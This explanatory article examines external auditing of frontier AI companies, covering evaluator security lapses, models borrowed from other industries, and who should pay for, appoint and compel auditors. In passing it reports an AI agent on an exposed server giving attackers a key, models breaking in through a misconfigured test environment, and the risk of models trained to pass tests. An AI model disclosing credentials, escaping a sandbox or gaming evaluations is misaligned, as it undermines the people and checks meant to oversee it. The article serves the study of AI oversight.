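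The theft also showed how a small evaluator can lose control of its systems. A METR researcher had put an AI-written app on a personal server, and a flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. The attackers found the server and asked an AI agent running on it for the key. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models attacked METR more persistently. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly exposed a way to query one of its databases, which also mistakenly contained some outputs from non-public models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tested the same entry point but didn't find out how to exploit it, and METR believes they obtained no sensitive data. It has since hired a head of security and planned to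 add a full-time security engineer.

These near misses give developers good reason to be cautious. A thief who wants Larkfield's secrets may find it easier to attack a 35-person nonprofit than Larkfield itself, and a nonprofit that works with four companies holds secrets from all of them. Evaluators' mistakes can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* traces three break-ins by its models to a third-party evaluator's misconfigured test environment, which had left the models connected to the internet.

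Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the company's premises and devices, so that its most sensitive data never leave. METR already does this at Anthropic. An alternative is a sealed computing environment in which neither side can see the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the British institute have tried this, but only with small models that the company doesn't sell.

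### What other industries do

The Belfer Center team, which found public responses to so few evaluators' findings, also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that AI companies would respond more consistently under formal mechanisms, inspired by those industries, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. An evaluator who found a fault at Larkfield would then have a right to see the evidence, and Larkfield would have to reply and fix the fault. Someone would verify the fix and check later whether it had lasted.

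Drug regulators must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. The United States adopted this rule after the medicine sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Legislators could require similar approval before a model's release, but a company can change an AI product every day, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. Approval before sale also wouldn't check Larkfield's claim, because that claim is about the speed of the company's research, which it doesn't sell.

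Nuclear energy offers a better model for work that stays inside a company, because American regulators station inspectors at the plants. AI regulators could also copy aviation's reporting of near misses, which California's law mostly leaves out. Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX crashes as a warning, because regulators had let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They also point to China's 2008 milk scandal, which damaged trust in many companies for years. A careful AI developer could similarly lose trust because of a rival's failure, which gives it a reason to want its rivals audited.

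Financial auditing is the closest model for checking a capability claim, because accountants regularly use confidential records to check what companies say about themselves and have rules for what to do when a company won't show them something. But auditors failed to stop the accounting scandals in which Enron and Wirecard collapsed, and heavy dependence on a few large clients is a known weakness of the profession. The public also tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, although accountants promise much less. An AI company could exploit the same misunderstanding by advertising a level 1 audit as proof that its claims were true.

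### Who pays, who appoints and who can compel

Reformers disagree about who should audit AI developers. Companies can pay for audits themselves, as Anthropic does with Accenture, or donors can fund evaluators such as METR. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Third Way also wants mandatory vetting before release, and points out that the government already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology.

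In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, set out another plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

The AI body would get most of its money from the industry, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. At first, companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that companies could not train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading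 developers.

| | Company-paid auditor | Donor-funded evaluator | Government inspectorate | Industry standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Accenture at Anthropic | METR | Amodei's proposed agency | Hassabis's proposed body |
| Who pays | The audited company | Donors, with free model use from companies | Taxpayers, or companies through compulsory fees | Mostly the industry |
| Who appoints | The company | The evaluator hires its own staff, but the company decides whether to admit them | The government | A mixed board, though the proposal doesn't settle who would choose it |
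| Who can compel | Nobody, unless a law requires the audit | Nobody | The agency | Nobody at first; later it could keep a model off the US market |
| Could it check Larkfield's claim? | If Larkfield agrees | If Larkfield agrees | If the law covers internal work | Not through tests before release |

Hassabis's plan won unusually broad support. Kahn reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and that David Sacks, who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government control. Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally be running before the end of the year, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing it in mid-September.

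FINRA's record is a reason for doubt. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but did not use the label in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG may have a reason to be strict, since people in its field sue brokers, but it based its count on public records that others can check.

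AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told reporters that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met them and a precise plan for making them mandatory. A larger problem for Larkfield's claim is that the body would test models shortly before release, so a company that kept its best model for its own research would never have to submit it.

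A government inspectorate could reach that model if legislators gave it the authority. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they worry about concentrating too much power over AI in one institution. CAISI has struggled to keep a director, which supports their doubt about hiring, although the British institute shows that a government can build a large technical team when it spends the money.

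They propose that private auditors check the claims and a public body supervise the auditors. The model is the board that Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. An equivalent for AI would set standards, inspect audits and bar bad auditors. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* also recommends accreditation, and proposes that governments, their contractors, grant-funded groups and AI companies each write some of the tests.

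Musk has suggested that companies test one another's models. Rivals could satisfy Chiodo's rule better than anyone else, and they would look hard for faults. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried this for safety. But it would be a poor way to check research speed, because Larkfield would have to show a competitor exactly how it had sped up.

If every frontier developer had to pay a levy and a public body assigned auditors, Larkfield would help fund its audit but could not choose or drop the auditor, much like a national bank and its supervisor. Brundage and colleagues mention levies and payment by insurers as alternatives, but recommend neither because there is little evidence on how well such schemes work.

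### Is it too early?

Some people think auditing is premature because nobody has settled what a safe AI company looks like. Brundage and colleagues accept that no detailed criteria have general support. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar problem with OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, which it described as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites for requirements such as third-party audits. Without agreed criteria, two honest auditors could examine Larkfield and reach opposite conclusions. If regulators fixed the criteria too soon, companies would train their models to pass tests that might not measure anything important.

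In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, wrote that outside assessments could help confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise "in appropriate contexts". That is a reasonable description of the benefits, but without a legal duty, developers decide which contexts are appropriate and can delay assessments.

Supporters reply that people usually develop standards by doing the work. American law began requiring some certification of aircraft in 1926, with the backing of industry leaders, and the rules became much stricter after a collision over the Grand Canyon thirty years later. AI evaluators have begun to learn in the same way. For example, METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey gives the next auditor specific reasons to distrust such surveys. Brundage and colleagues would keep an audit's goals fixed and let its methods change.

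Outside testing alone will not make companies act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that it also needs measurement standards, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she said, it could become "a checkbox exercise".

The objection is strong against an auditor who certifies that a company is safe, but much weaker against one who checks a factual claim. An auditor can check whether Larkfield's research has doubled in speed, by Larkfield's own definition, without a theory of safety. Regulators could start by requiring any developer that makes such a claim to publish its definition and baseline and keep the underlying records. Larkfield would need a definition and baseline to calculate the figure anyway, and publishing them would reveal very little about how it does its research.
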